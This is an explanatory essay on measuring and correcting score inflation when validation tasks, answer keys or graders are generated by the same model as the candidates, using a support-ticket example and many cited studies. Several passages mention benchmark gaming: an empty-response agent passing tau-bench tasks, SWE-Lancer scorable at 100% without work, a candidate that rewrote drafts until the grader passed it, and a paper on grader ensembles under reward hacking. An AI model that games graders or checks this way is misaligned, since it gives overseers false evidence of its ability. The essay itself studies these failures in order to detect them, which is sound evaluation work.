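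## How to detect the inflation

A team can't tell how inflated a validation score is without something to compare it with, such as the control scores the molecule designers had. Real tasks give the most informative comparison, but a team that doesn't have any yet can detect part of the inflation with some easier tests.

### A small set of real tasks

A team can check a synthetic validation set against an anchor set, a small set of real tasks with independently established answers. The company could pick 150 customer tickets at random, have its support staff label them, and run the winning prompt on them. The validation score minus the score on these tickets is an estimate of the inflation.

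If the prompt scores *g* on *n* generated tickets and *r* on *m* real ones, the 95% margin on the gap is

1.96 × √(g(1 − g)/n + r(1 − r)/m)

The prompt scores 85% on the 1,000 generated tickets and 68% on the 150 real ones (102 correct). The gap is 17 points, plus or minus 8, so the score is clearly inflated, by somewhere between 9 and 25 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the real tickets. Even unlimited generated tickets would only reduce the margin from 7.8 points to 7.5.

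Smaller gaps need many more real tickets. The table assumes a validation score of 85% on 1,000 generated tickets.

| Accuracy on real tickets | Gap | Real tickets for a margin as large as the gap | Real tickets for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 17 points | 30 | 60 |
| 75% | 10 points | 75 | 165 |
| 80% | 5 points | 310 | 840 |

With 310 real tickets, the company would detect a true gap of 5 points only about half the time, because the measured gap must be about 5 points to be significant and would fall below that as often as above it. Even if 150 tickets show no significant gap, the score may be inflated by several points.

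The gap doesn't show whether the inflation comes from wrong answer keys or from unrepresentative tickets. To separate them, the staff can relabel a random sample of the generated tickets. The key term is the prompt's score by the old key minus its score by the new labels, which was 5 points in the ticket example. Because both scores come from the same tickets, about 135 relabelled tickets are enough for a margin of 5 points, fewer than half the 310 above.

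Generated tickets may also simply be easier than real ones, which would inflate every candidate's score alike. The company can check this with a candidate that has no connection to the generator, such as the support staff's hand-written classifier, which scores 73% on the generated tickets and 74% on the real ones:

(85 − 73) − (68 − 74) = 18 points

This is how much more the prompt's score is inflated than the classifier's. Any difference in difficulty that affects both equally cancels out. The margin of error is about 11 points if the four scores' sampling errors are independent, and smaller if the two candidates tend to fail on the same tickets.

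These 150 tickets show that the generated set favours the prompt, but they don't establish that the classifier is better. Its 6-point lead on real tickets has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the company would need roughly 440 real tickets to reduce that margin to 6 points.

An anchor set can also miss rare problems. A kind of ticket that makes up 1% of real traffic has a 22% chance of not appearing among 150 tickets. If the staff mislabel some tickets, the estimate of inflation will be wrong too.

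### Two generators that test each other's candidates

A team without real tasks can use a second generator. The team asks two models, A and B, to each write a prompt and a set of tickets, then scores both prompts on both sets.

| | A's tickets | B's tickets |
|---|---|---|
| A's prompt | 88% | 79% |
| B's prompt | 80% | 87% |

The own-set advantage is half the difference between the scores on each model's own tickets and the scores on the other model's tickets:

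(88 + 87 − 79 − 80)/2 = 8 points

This calculation works even if one prompt is better than the other or one set is harder. Suppose each score is the prompt's strength plus the set's easiness, plus a bonus if the prompt and the tickets come from the same model. The strength of A's prompt is part of both the 88, which the formula adds, and the 79, which it subtracts, so it cancels. The easiness of A's tickets is part of both the 88 and the 80, so it cancels too. The same happens for B, and only the average of the two bonuses remains.

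With 1,000 tickets in each set, the margin is about 2.3 points if the sampling errors are independent, so an advantage of 8 points is well beyond chance. Yuan et al. and Xu et al. used more elaborate versions of this comparison to measure self-bias.

The test gives only the average of the two models' bonuses. If the two prompts are equally good, each model's bonus is 8 points. If A's prompt is really 3 points better, A's bonus is 5 points and B's is 11.

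The own-set advantage doesn't reveal errors that both models share. Suppose both models label complaints about missing refunds as delivery problems, and both prompts repeat the mistake. If this adds 5 points to each of the four scores, the own-set advantage is still 8 points. Two models with identical habits would show no own-set advantage, however inflated their scores were. A positive own-set advantage is therefore evidence of a problem, but an advantage of zero doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

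Testing only one model's candidate on several models' sets takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) had GPT-5-nano write 10,000 student course reviews, each covering one to three of 20 topics, such as workload or exam fairness. They trained a small language model, BERT, to detect the topics and measured its F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the topics that are present and reports few that are absent.

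| Reviews used for testing | F1 |
|---|---|
| Held-out part of the original 10,000 | 0.277 |
| Another set by GPT-5-nano | 0.376 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.318 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.233 |

Aperstein and Apartsin compare the detector's scores on other models' sets with its 0.277 on a GPT-5-nano set, and conclude that it doesn't depend on one generator's patterns. But the detector scored 0.376 on another GPT-5-nano set, so changing the set alone can move the score by about 0.10. Its scores on the other models' sets were all lower than 0.376, by 0.055 to 0.143. Neither comparison settles the question, because the sets may differ in difficulty, and controlling for that would require detectors trained on the other models' reviews.

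### Candidates that should fail

Another easy test is to score candidates that can't do the task. The engineer could remove the text from every ticket, assign every ticket to the most common category, or deliberately damage a working prompt. If one of these scores well, a high score on the validation set doesn't show that a candidate can do the task.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o resolved 35%. Some of the tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them if it leaves the booking unchanged, even if it doesn't know the airline's rules.

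The problem is common even in benchmarks that were not made by the same generator as the candidates. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had scoring methods that could misjudge whether an agent had completed a task, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts. In one, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

Sometimes the fault is in the measure and not in the tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of AI agents' behaviour are safe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are labelled unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models tested. If a share π of the items is positive, a candidate that always answers "positive" has an F1 of

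2π/(1 + π)

The model best at recognising safe records, o3-mini, scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

A simple rule may do well on generated tickets, as sorting by variance did on simulated causal data. This doesn't prove that the scores are inflated, because real tickets may have the same pattern. If a rule that looks for invoice numbers identifies most billing tickets in the generated set, the engineer should also test it on real tickets.

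When the candidates are trained models, a team can also shuffle the training labels and train again. Aperstein and Apartsin did this with their course reviews, and F1 fell from 0.276 to 0.182. Marking every topic as present in every review scores 0.183, so the model trained on shuffled labels had learned nothing useful. Two of the seven models trained on the correct labels also scored 0.183, because they marked every topic as present.

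The shuffling test shows that the text of the generated reviews helps predict their labels, but not that the same relation holds in real reviews. A model that relied on invoice numbers would also fail after shuffling, so a set with that shortcut would pass the test.

### Deliberate faults as substitutes for real ones

Damaging a good candidate is a more demanding test of the validation set than using an empty one. If the engineer deletes the definition of the delivery category from a prompt, the prompt's score on delivery tickets should fall. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they make small changes to a correct program and measure the share of the altered versions, called mutants, that the tests detect. This share is the mutation score.

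A good mutation score is reassuring only if mutants resemble real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, 2025) cites several studies of ordinary software which found that tests that detect mutants often detect real bugs too. Nobody had systematically checked this for deep learning systems before.

The evidence for ordinary software is also less settled than this suggests. Earlier work on human-written tests found that the link between mutation score and real bugs largely disappeared among test suites of the same size. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis with more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. The tests covered 318 methods from 17 Java projects, each with a known bug and a corrected version.

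When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, the mutation score helped predict which models' tests would detect the real bugs, even among suites of equal size. When they wrote tests from the buggy code, Zhao and colleagues couldn't use mutation testing, because it requires every test to pass on the original program and would discard the tests that reveal the bug. A team that generates a program and its tests together has the same problem whenever the program is wrong.

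*RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared real bugs with deliberately inserted ones (mutants). Twelve language models reviewed 42 hardware designs, once with a bug from model-written code and once with a mutant. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%). This may be because a mutant changes one visible symbol, such as a comparison sign, while a bug in generated code is surrounded by code that looks right. The models also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs, which a test using only faulty designs would not reveal.

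A validation set that gives deliberately damaged candidates high scores is certainly faulty, but one that gives them low scores may still miss mistakes that occur naturally. Random damage is also unlikely to reproduce the mistakes that a candidate shares with the answer key. An engineer who suspects a shared mistake can test for it directly, for example by adding an instruction to a candidate prompt to file all complaints about missing refunds under delivery. If the prompt's score rises, the answer key probably contains the same mistake.

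### Telling real tasks from generated ones

A team can also test whether generated tasks look different from real ones. It mixes equal numbers of both, hides their sources, and either asks people or a language model to identify the generated ones or trains a classifier on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. Accuracy near 50% means the judge or classifier can't tell the two sets apart, while accuracy near 100% means they differ in some obvious way.

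Testing whether a judge can tell generated inputs from real ones doesn't show how large the inflation is. The input term can't exceed the total variation distance between the generated and real inputs. If a judge flags 90% of generated tickets and 20% of real ones as generated, that distance is at least 0.70, so the input term could be large. It could also be zero if the judge relied on something that doesn't affect the candidates, such as a preference for complete sentences. If the judge can't tell the sets apart, the distance may still be large, because a better judge might succeed.

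Aperstein and Apartsin generated course reviews that were easy to distinguish from real ones, but the difference apparently had little effect on the score. GPT-5.4 flagged 97.5% of the generated reviews as synthetic but only 15% of real reviews. BERT, trained on the generated reviews, still had nearly the same F1 on generated reviews (0.409) as on real student feedback (0.402) across nine topics that both sets covered.

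The judge seems to have recognised the style of the reviews. It flagged only 37% of generated sentences, compared with 16% of real ones, so the signs were weak in each sentence but added up over a whole review. To check that the number of topics wasn't responsible, the researchers combined sentences from different real reviews into new reviews covering several topics. The judge flagged only 19% of these.

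The nearly equal F1 scores are weaker evidence than they look. The real reviews shown to the judge came from an online computer science programme, while BERT's score comes from a different collection of much shorter comments. An automatic check also found that the text did not support about a quarter of the generated reviews' labels. Wrong labels can lower a score and easier text can raise it, so these effects may have cancelled out. BERT reached 0.767 after training on real feedback, so the model in the comparison was weak.

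In an experiment by Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, an obvious difference between real and generated text came with a large loss in usefulness. They used three versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write news headlines on given topics. They report the result of a real-or-generated test as

1 − 2|a − 0.5|

where *a* is the classifier's balanced accuracy. The result is 1 if the classifier is only guessing and 0 if it separates the two sets perfectly. The headlines scored 0.04 to 0.09, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 95–98%. Topic classifiers trained on them scored only 48–57% as high on real headlines as those trained on real ones. This experiment concerned training data, so it doesn't measure the inflation of a validation score, but the generated headlines clearly differed from real ones in more than style.

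A real-or-generated test usually uses only the inputs, so it can't detect wrong labels. When Simionescu and Costa flipped a growing share of the labels in an artificial dataset, the test result did not change consistently, although the data became less useful for training. In another experiment, they replaced a growing share of the generated examples with copies of the training data. The generated data then looked more realistic but improved the classifiers less. Something similar could happen if the engineer included a few real tickets in the request and the model wrote close variations of them. The generated tickets would look authentic but cover only a few kinds of problem.

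The choice of judge also matters. In three earlier rounds of 60 reviews each, Aperstein and Apartsin found that a model judge was right only 43–52% of the time, no better than guessing. Human judges can be fooled too, as they were by the simulated users in *SWE-Together*.

The test is more useful if the team then checks whether the detectable difference affects the score. Suppose the prompt scores 88% on the tickets that a classifier confidently identifies as generated, but 76% on those it mistakes for real. This would suggest that the artificial features make tickets easier, and the team could look for those features. However, the team can't use generated tickets, even the most realistic ones, to measure how the prompt handles kinds of ticket the model never wrote.

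### Claims and their opposites

Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that can prove two models share errors even when nobody knows the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each model about both separately. For example, one pair is "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both have accepted the same false claim.

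The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which this happens. It can't be higher than false agreement, the share of pairs on which both models accept the false claim.

Gorbett and colleagues give an example in which two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%, so the test is enough to prove 6 of the 10 shared errors without labels.

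The other four escape because at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The table shows every way two models can share an error on a pair.

| Both models accept the false claim, and ... | Second model accepts the true claim | Second model rejects the true claim |
|---|---|---|
| **First model accepts the true claim** | Counted | Missed |
| **First model rejects the true claim** | Missed | Missed |

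If both models say that 61 is larger than 72 and deny that it is smaller, their answers are consistent, so a consistency test can't distinguish them from two correct answers. If one model accepts both claims and the other accepts only "larger", the first model must have made a mistake. But the test can't show that the second model is wrong, so it can't prove that they share the error.

The floor is also uncertain in a small sample. With six pairs out of 100, the 95% interval is about 2% to 13%. The share of pairs with at least one claim that both models accept is an upper limit on false agreement, but it is rarely useful because two accurate models agree on the true claim in most pairs.

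On four datasets, the floor accounted for 71–98% of false agreement between the models' written answers. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes, and correcting for it lowered the range to 30–78%. With probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, the floor accounted for only 5–39% on three of the datasets. The probes had learned from both claims in each pair, which encouraged consistent answers. The test therefore works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, even if they are often wrong.

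The test also depends on the two claims in each pair being opposites. If both are true, two accurate models will accept both, and the test will count a shared error that never happened. Gorbett and colleagues took their pairs from existing datasets, but most teams would have to write their own. "This ticket is about billing" and "This ticket is about delivery" are not opposites, because a ticket can be about both or neither.

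The engineer can't apply the test to the existing answer key, because a key with one category per ticket never contradicts itself. They would have to ask the model that wrote the key two separate questions, whether a ticket belongs in billing and whether it belongs somewhere else, then ask the candidate the same questions. For graders, the questions could be whether a reply is acceptable and whether it is unacceptable.

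A team can find some of the remaining shared errors by reviewing the claims on which either model was least confident. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted, least confident first. In the top tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. A team needs labels to train the probes but not to rank the claims.

### Errors that every scorer shares

Collecting scores from more graders can't solve the problem if all the graders make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved this for graders that give numerical scores. They write the score that grader *j* gives to response *a* on task *x* as

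score = q(x, a) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, a)

Here *q* is the response's true quality. The offset *b* is how lenient or strict the grader is on that task, and it is the same for every response. The error *e* varies from response to response and averages zero over the responses the candidate might produce.

Let *h(x, a)* be any function that also averages zero over those responses. Adding *h* to the true quality and subtracting it from every grader's error changes the true qualities and the errors, but leaves all the scores, and therefore every disagreement between the graders, the same. The scores alone therefore can't identify an error that all the graders share and that varies between responses. Identifying it requires a separate measure of quality (an external anchor) or additional assumptions about the structure of the errors.

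Suppose three graders all give one reply 8 points and another 6. At least two explanations fit these scores:

| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Score from every grader** | **8** | **6** |
| True quality, if the graders are right | 8 | 6 |
| Shared error, if the graders are right | 0 | 0 |
| True quality, if they share a mistake | 6 | 8 |
| Shared error, if they share a mistake | +2 | −2 |

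If the graders share the mistake, the company picks the worse reply. Their perfect agreement fits both explanations equally well.

The consistency floor doesn't contradict this result, because it relies on the added assumption that exactly one claim in each pair is true. An anchor set provides the external measure.

Averaging the scores of several graders reduces only the errors they don't share. If the shared error and each grader's independent error both have a standard deviation of 2 points, a single grader's total error has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Averaging ten graders reduces it to 2.1, but no number of graders can bring it below 2. Disagreement between the graders reflects only their independent errors, so it can be small even when the shared error is large.

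In an experiment by Afrin and Shihab, graders picked the best of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. When the scores of five graders were averaged, the chosen answer was correct about 3 percentage points more often than with a single grader, and its quality was overstated less. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the size of the improvement may not apply elsewhere.

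Errors in an anchor can look like errors that the graders share. If the support staff rate a good reply 2 points too low, all three graders will seem to have rated it 2 points too high. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in an anchor always have this effect, and that a second anchor can correct for it. The team measures each grader's errors once against each anchor and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The anchors' errors cancel out on average if they are unrelated to each other and to the graders' errors.

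Two language models are unlikely to meet that condition. Afrin and Shihab kept two models from different families out of the group of graders and compared the two models' ratings. The rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, where the models tended to prefer opposite answers. The correction is more credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as a program that checks the final answer and a separate model that rates it. The correction can also require a lot of data. On the one real task where Afrin and Shihab could apply their full method, 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful limit on the error, and they estimated that a precise limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

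## How to build a held-out check that does not depend on the generator

Practitioners quoted in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) called checking synthetic data a bottleneck. One team rated generated items as high quality if the model that produced them was more than 90% confident, and the participant who described this noted that the logic was circular. A team can avoid this circularity by replacing the parts of a check that come from the generator, which it can do one at a time.

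### Who produced each part

The table describes the ticket company's check before and after a redesign, including the grader for drafted replies.

| Part of the check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The model that wrote the prompts | Customers, in the two weeks after the engineer fixed the prompts |
| Answers | The same model, which attached a category to each ticket | Two members of staff, who label each ticket without seeing any candidate's answer |
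| Grades, for drafted replies | The same model | Another company's model, corrected with staff grades on a random sample |
| Selection signal | The validation score, which also serves as the forecast | Generated tickets pick the best of the 100 prompts, then real tickets compare it once with the staff's classifier |

Changing one row doesn't repair the others.

### Real tasks collected after the candidates are fixed

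Tickets that arrive after the engineer has finalised the prompts can't have influenced them. The engineer should then sample these tickets at random, because choosing them by hand could favour one prompt, even unintentionally.

The main drawbacks are the wait and the labelling time. Detecting score inflation of about five points takes several hundred tickets. If two people each label the same 300 tickets at two minutes a ticket, they need 20 hours in total.

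Real inputs can still be paired with reference answers that came from a model. In the two company datasets that van Elburg and colleagues used, the reference answers were replies from internal chatbots that people had edited. Any wording or mistakes the editors left in could favour a candidate that resembles the original chatbot.

The same problem can affect the support staff's classifier. If the people who wrote its rules also label the tickets, they may repeat their own mistakes in the answer key, and the classifier's matching mistakes will be scored as correct. The key would be independent of the prompts but not of the classifier, so the company should ask somebody else to label the tickets.

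### Answers from execution, measurement or people

For some tasks, a team can compute or measure the answer. A drug company can test a molecule in a laboratory, and a programming team can run code, which is much cheaper.

Running code guarantees only that the expected outputs match what some program does. *BenchEvolver* generates a new programming problem by first writing its reference solution and then running that solution to get the expected outputs. If the solution has a bug, the answer key will have it too. The system therefore checks the outputs of the public examples by three routes:

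- the reference solution itself
- a brute-force solver, which is a simple and usually slow program written from the problem statement alone
- a language model that reads only the statement and works out what the outputs should be

If all three agree, the problem passes this stage. If they disagree, the system tries to repair the reference solution, the brute-force solver or the statement, and rejects the problem after three failed repairs. For problems that pass, it then runs the brute-force solver on the hidden tests to look for further disagreements.

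The two added routes are developed without access to the reference solution, so they avoid the problem of tests written after the code. A brute-force solver is unlikely to contain the same coding mistake as an efficient one. But both added routes could be based on the same misreading of an ambiguous problem statement. The brute-force solver is also too slow for the largest inputs, so the expected outputs for those tests come only from the reference solution.

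Claude Opus 4.7 later judged 89.9% to 97.7% of the accepted problems valid, depending on which model wrote them. The 91-problem benchmark built with the system therefore includes only new problems that also passed human review.

Scientific programming tasks often have no brute-force solution, so *BenchEvolver* has a model write several new solutions from the problem statement and requires the best one to pass at least half of the tests. This check detects statements that omit something important. It doesn't establish that the science is right, because the model may share what the paper calls "numerical blind spots" with the reference solution.

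### Splitting data by generator instead of by item

Holding out all the data from one generator is a stricter test than the usual random split, which leaves the generator's patterns in both the development and test sets. The engineer could develop prompts on one model's tickets and score them on another's.

*BenchEvolver* includes a held-out check written by a different model. The model gpt-oss-20b wrote harder versions of existing programming problems, trained on them, and then attempted 35 problems that Gemini-3-Flash had written. Its success rate rose from 30.5% to 38.2%, compared with 33.7% after training on the original problems. So at least part of what it learned wasn't specific to the problems it wrote.

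However, the test has only 35 problems, and the advantage over training on the original problems is fewer than two of them. Both models also used the same procedure to make problems harder, which may have given the training and test problems shared features. The experiments on cross-family pairs showed that using a model from another company doesn't remove all shared errors.

Tests that other people built are usually more independent. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work through a computer's command line. They started with 639 tasks and had a model make each one harder by extending its solution, then updating the instructions and the program that checks the result. The system accepted a task only if its solution passed the check in a fresh environment. After 15 rounds, they had 37,484 tasks at about $0.05 each, while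 human-written ones often cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

A task that passes its own check is solvable but may not resemble real work, so Li and colleagues tested the trained model, Qwen3.5-27B, on three separate benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training | What it shares with the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 41.2% | 49.4% | The software that runs the agent |
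| Terminal-Bench Hard | 100 | 22.7% | 32.0% | The same software; the tasks are also synthetic, but from another project |
| Long-Horizon Terminal Bench | 46 | 18.1% | 22.1% | The same software and several of the same authors |

The last benchmark gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The model improved on all three benchmarks, which is much better evidence than a higher score on its own training tasks would be. But they are not equally independent, and part of the gain could come from practice with the shared software.

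Another experiment makes it less likely that this explanation fully accounts for the result. Li and colleagues trained the same model on examples from five other collections of command-line tasks, holding the amount of training text constant. Those collections raised its Terminal-Bench 2 score by at most 1.5 points, while the new tasks raised it by 5.6.

The researchers also checked for copying by comparing the instructions of sampled training tasks with those of every benchmark task. They found no shared run of 13 tokens, which makes direct copying unlikely, although they did not compare solutions or checking programs.

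### Combining several generators

A team that can't get independent tasks can combine tests from several models so that their individual biases partly cancel. Yuan and colleagues developed such a method, called Silencer, with four steps:

1. **Shared attributes.** Each model lists the topics and other attributes that questions should cover. Every model then sees all the lists, merges them and writes its questions from the merged version.
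2. **Cross-paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen model rewords each question, so that one model's questions no longer share one style.
3. **Label calibration.** All the models answer each question. The model that wrote it compares their answers and reasoning with its own label and decides whether to change the label.
4. **Weighting by agreement.** The method merges the models' tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged test.

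In the last step, the weights and the merged test depend on each other, so the algorithm finds them iteratively. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's average score across the tests. It then sets each test's weight to the correlation between that test's scores and those averages, and repeats with the new weights until they stop changing.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, language understanding and common-sense reasoning, with two ways of generating questions. On average, the correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, while self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The method used about 30% more tokens. The table shows what each stage added in mathematics, with one of the two ways of generating questions.

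| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Written by one model | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With the first three steps | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| With tests also merged in equal parts | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| With weighting by agreement | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Merging the tests had by far the largest effect, so a team could get most of the benefit without the more complicated steps. The weights are also unreliable with few generators. Weighting reduced self-bias from 0.008 to 0.005 with seven generators, but only from 0.031 to 0.030 with three.

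The method can't reveal or remove an error that all the generators share, and it may not correct one that most of them share. Suppose six of seven models label complaints about missing refunds as delivery, and the seventh correctly labels them as billing. During label calibration, the seventh model is shown six answers that contradict its own and may change its correct label. If it keeps the label, its test will rank candidates differently from the other six tests and may get less weight.

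Measured label accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the wrong labels remained. The two main results, self-bias and correlation, don't reflect this because neither detects inflation that all the models share. The merged test is therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting how well any of them will perform.

### Correcting a model grader with a few human grades

The company can afford to have its staff grade 200 drafted replies, but a model could grade 10,000. The staff's grades are accurate but few, and the model's are plentiful but biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, combines the two. It takes the model's average grade and subtracts the model's average error, as measured on the items that people also graded:

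estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

Here *f* is the model's grade, *y* is the staff's grade, *N* is the number of replies that only the model graded, and *n* is the number that both graded. A grade is 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(var(f − y)/n + var(f)/N)

Suppose the staff judge 120 of the 200 replies good. The model passes 108 of those and also passes 24 of the 80 bad ones, so it passes 132 in all. Its average error is (132 − 120)/200, or 6 points. It passes 67% of the other 10,000 replies, so the corrected estimate is 67 − 6 = 61%. The staff and the model disagree on 36 of the 200 replies, which gives a margin of 5.9 points.

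| Method | Estimated share of good replies | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's grades alone | 67% | 0.9 points, ignoring bias |
| Staff's grades alone | 60% | 6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 61% | 5.9 points |
| Weighted version | 60.6% | 5.4 points |
| Correction by the model's error rates | 61.7% | 8.7 points |

The weighted version multiplies the model's grades by a number λ in both parts of the formula, which here gives 60 + λ(67 − 66). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result stays unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, even if the grader is biased. A λ of 0 ignores the model's grades, and a λ of 1 gives the original formula. The best value in this example is about 0.63.

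The last row uses an older method, which estimates how often the model passes good replies and how often it passes bad ones, then uses those rates to solve for the true share of good replies. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this method is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. By their formulas, it does worse in this example than using the staff's grades alone.

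The benefit depends on how accurately the model grades. Here its 10,000 grades reduce the margin only from 6.8 points to 5.9. If it passed 98% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, the margin would fall to 2.7 points, about the same as with 1,300 staff grades.

The staff must grade a random sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the estimate is biased if the missing labels aren't missing at random, as would happen if the staff skipped the long, difficult replies. The company also shouldn't use the same 200 replies to refine the grader's instructions, because reusing the data that trained the grader makes the margin of error too narrow.

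The 6-point correction also applies only to the candidate that wrote those replies. The earlier candidate that rewrote each draft until the grader passed it had a score inflated by 18 points, so subtracting 6 would still leave it 12 points too high. The staff need to grade a sample from each candidate they want to compare.

Prediction-powered inference corrects errors in the grades but does not make the tasks more representative. Suppose the company applies it to the 1,000 generated tickets, using the answer key in place of the grader and having staff relabel a random sample. The prompt's score would fall from 85% to about 80%, its true accuracy on generated tickets. That would still be 12 points above its accuracy in real use, because correcting the grades does not add the kinds of ticket the generator never wrote. The basic method assumes that the items people grade and the items only the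 model grades come from the same source. To forecast performance in real use, both must come from real use.

### Limiting access to the held-out set

Even a fully independent test set stops being independent if a team keeps using it to choose between candidates. Suppose the best prompt gets 68% on 300 real tickets, and the engineer writes 20 revisions, scores them all on the same tickets and keeps the best. Each score has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so if the revisions are all equally good and their sampling errors are independent, the winner's score will be about 5 points too high on average.

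Scoring only one finalist avoids this entirely. If the engineer needs more than one result, the company can restrict how much information each result gives. Pintelas and Livieris's limit on luck, s × √(2 ln M), helps show why, where *M* is the number of prompts the engineer could have ended up with. If the engineer gets five yes-or-no answers about whether a new prompt beats the current one, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 possible outcomes, and the limit is 7 points. With five exact scores on 300 tickets, each score can take 301 values, so there are up to 301⁵ outcomes, and the limit is about 20 points.

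People rarely come close to these worst cases. Fregonara and colleagues found only a small advantage from picking the best of 30 configurations on a test set. But an automated system can test thousands of prompts, and it gets even more information if its feedback includes which tickets each prompt got wrong.

The company could therefore give the real tickets to a support manager who doesn't work on the prompts. The manager would run each finalist on them and report only whether it beat the current system. After a few uses, the manager could release the tickets to the engineer for development and collect new ones for the next test.

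Published research often allows more access to the held-out set than this. For each held-out benchmark and training set, *BenchEvolver* reports the saved version of gpt-oss-20b that scored highest on that benchmark, so the same scores were used to select the version and to evaluate it. The comparison between training sets is still fairly even because each had the same advantage. The improvement over the untrained model is probably somewhat overstated because there was only one version of that model to choose from.

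### When a shared generator is acceptable

A validation set made by the same generator as the candidates is useful for debugging. If a prompt returns a nonexistent category, or returns nothing for a long ticket, that is a real fault, whatever produced the ticket. Failures on generated tasks can be informative even when successes aren't, provided the engineer checks that the answer key is right.

The score can also give a rough upper limit on the real-world accuracy of a candidate from the same generator. If a generated prompt gets only 60% on tickets generated by the same model, the engineer can usually reject it without labelling any real ones. This doesn't work for unrelated candidates, since the staff's classifier scored slightly lower on the generated tickets than on real ones. It also doesn't work for tests that a team has deliberately made hard.

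*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this limit. With high probability, a model's real error is at least its error on generated items minus an allowance for sampling and for how differently the model performs on similar real and generated items. The proof assumes that the generator produces each kind of item in its real proportion. In practice, the researchers estimate those proportions from the generator, so the method can't detect that a kind is missing. The limit still holds if the missing items are hard, because real error is then higher than the estimate implies, but real error could be below the limit if they are easy.

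Sometimes the candidates' inputs in real use will also come from the generator. If customers' software used the same model to write tickets automatically, generated tickets could have the same distribution as real ones, and the input term would be zero. The company would still need a correct answer key. It would also have to generate new tickets whenever the software switched to another model.

A validation set from the candidates' own generator can also help a team choose among similar candidates when real data are scarce. Suppose the inflation of the 100 prompts' scores has a standard deviation of 3 points and is unrelated to how well they perform on real tickets. On 1,000 generated tickets, inflation and luck together add errors with a standard deviation of 3.2 points to the comparison. Luck alone adds errors of that size on about 210 real tickets, so the generated set is about as useful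 for choosing a prompt as 210 real tickets. It is only as useful as seven or eight real tickets for forecasting the winner's performance.

This may be why generated questions ranked retrieval settings well in the study by van Elburg and colleagues even though the scores were too high. Hu, Yuille and Zhou (2023) tested this more directly in *Synthetic Data as Validation*. They trained a neural network to outline liver tumours in CT scans and saved 60 versions during training. They then chose the best version using either five scans with real tumours or 150 synthetic scans, made by adding small, medium and large artificial tumours to 50 scans of healthy livers. The table shows how well the chosen versions outlined real tumours, on a scale from 0 to 100.

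| Tumours used in training | Test scans | Chosen with 5 real scans | Chosen with 150 synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Same dataset as the 5 scans | 26.7 | 27.0 |
| Real | Other hospitals | 31.1 | 32.0 |
| Synthetic | Same dataset as the 5 scans | 33.4 | 34.5 |
| Synthetic | Other hospitals | 33.3 | 35.4 |

Selecting models on the synthetic scans gave better results in all four comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. The paper's headline improvement from 26.7 to 34.5 comes mostly from training on synthetic tumours, not from validating on them.

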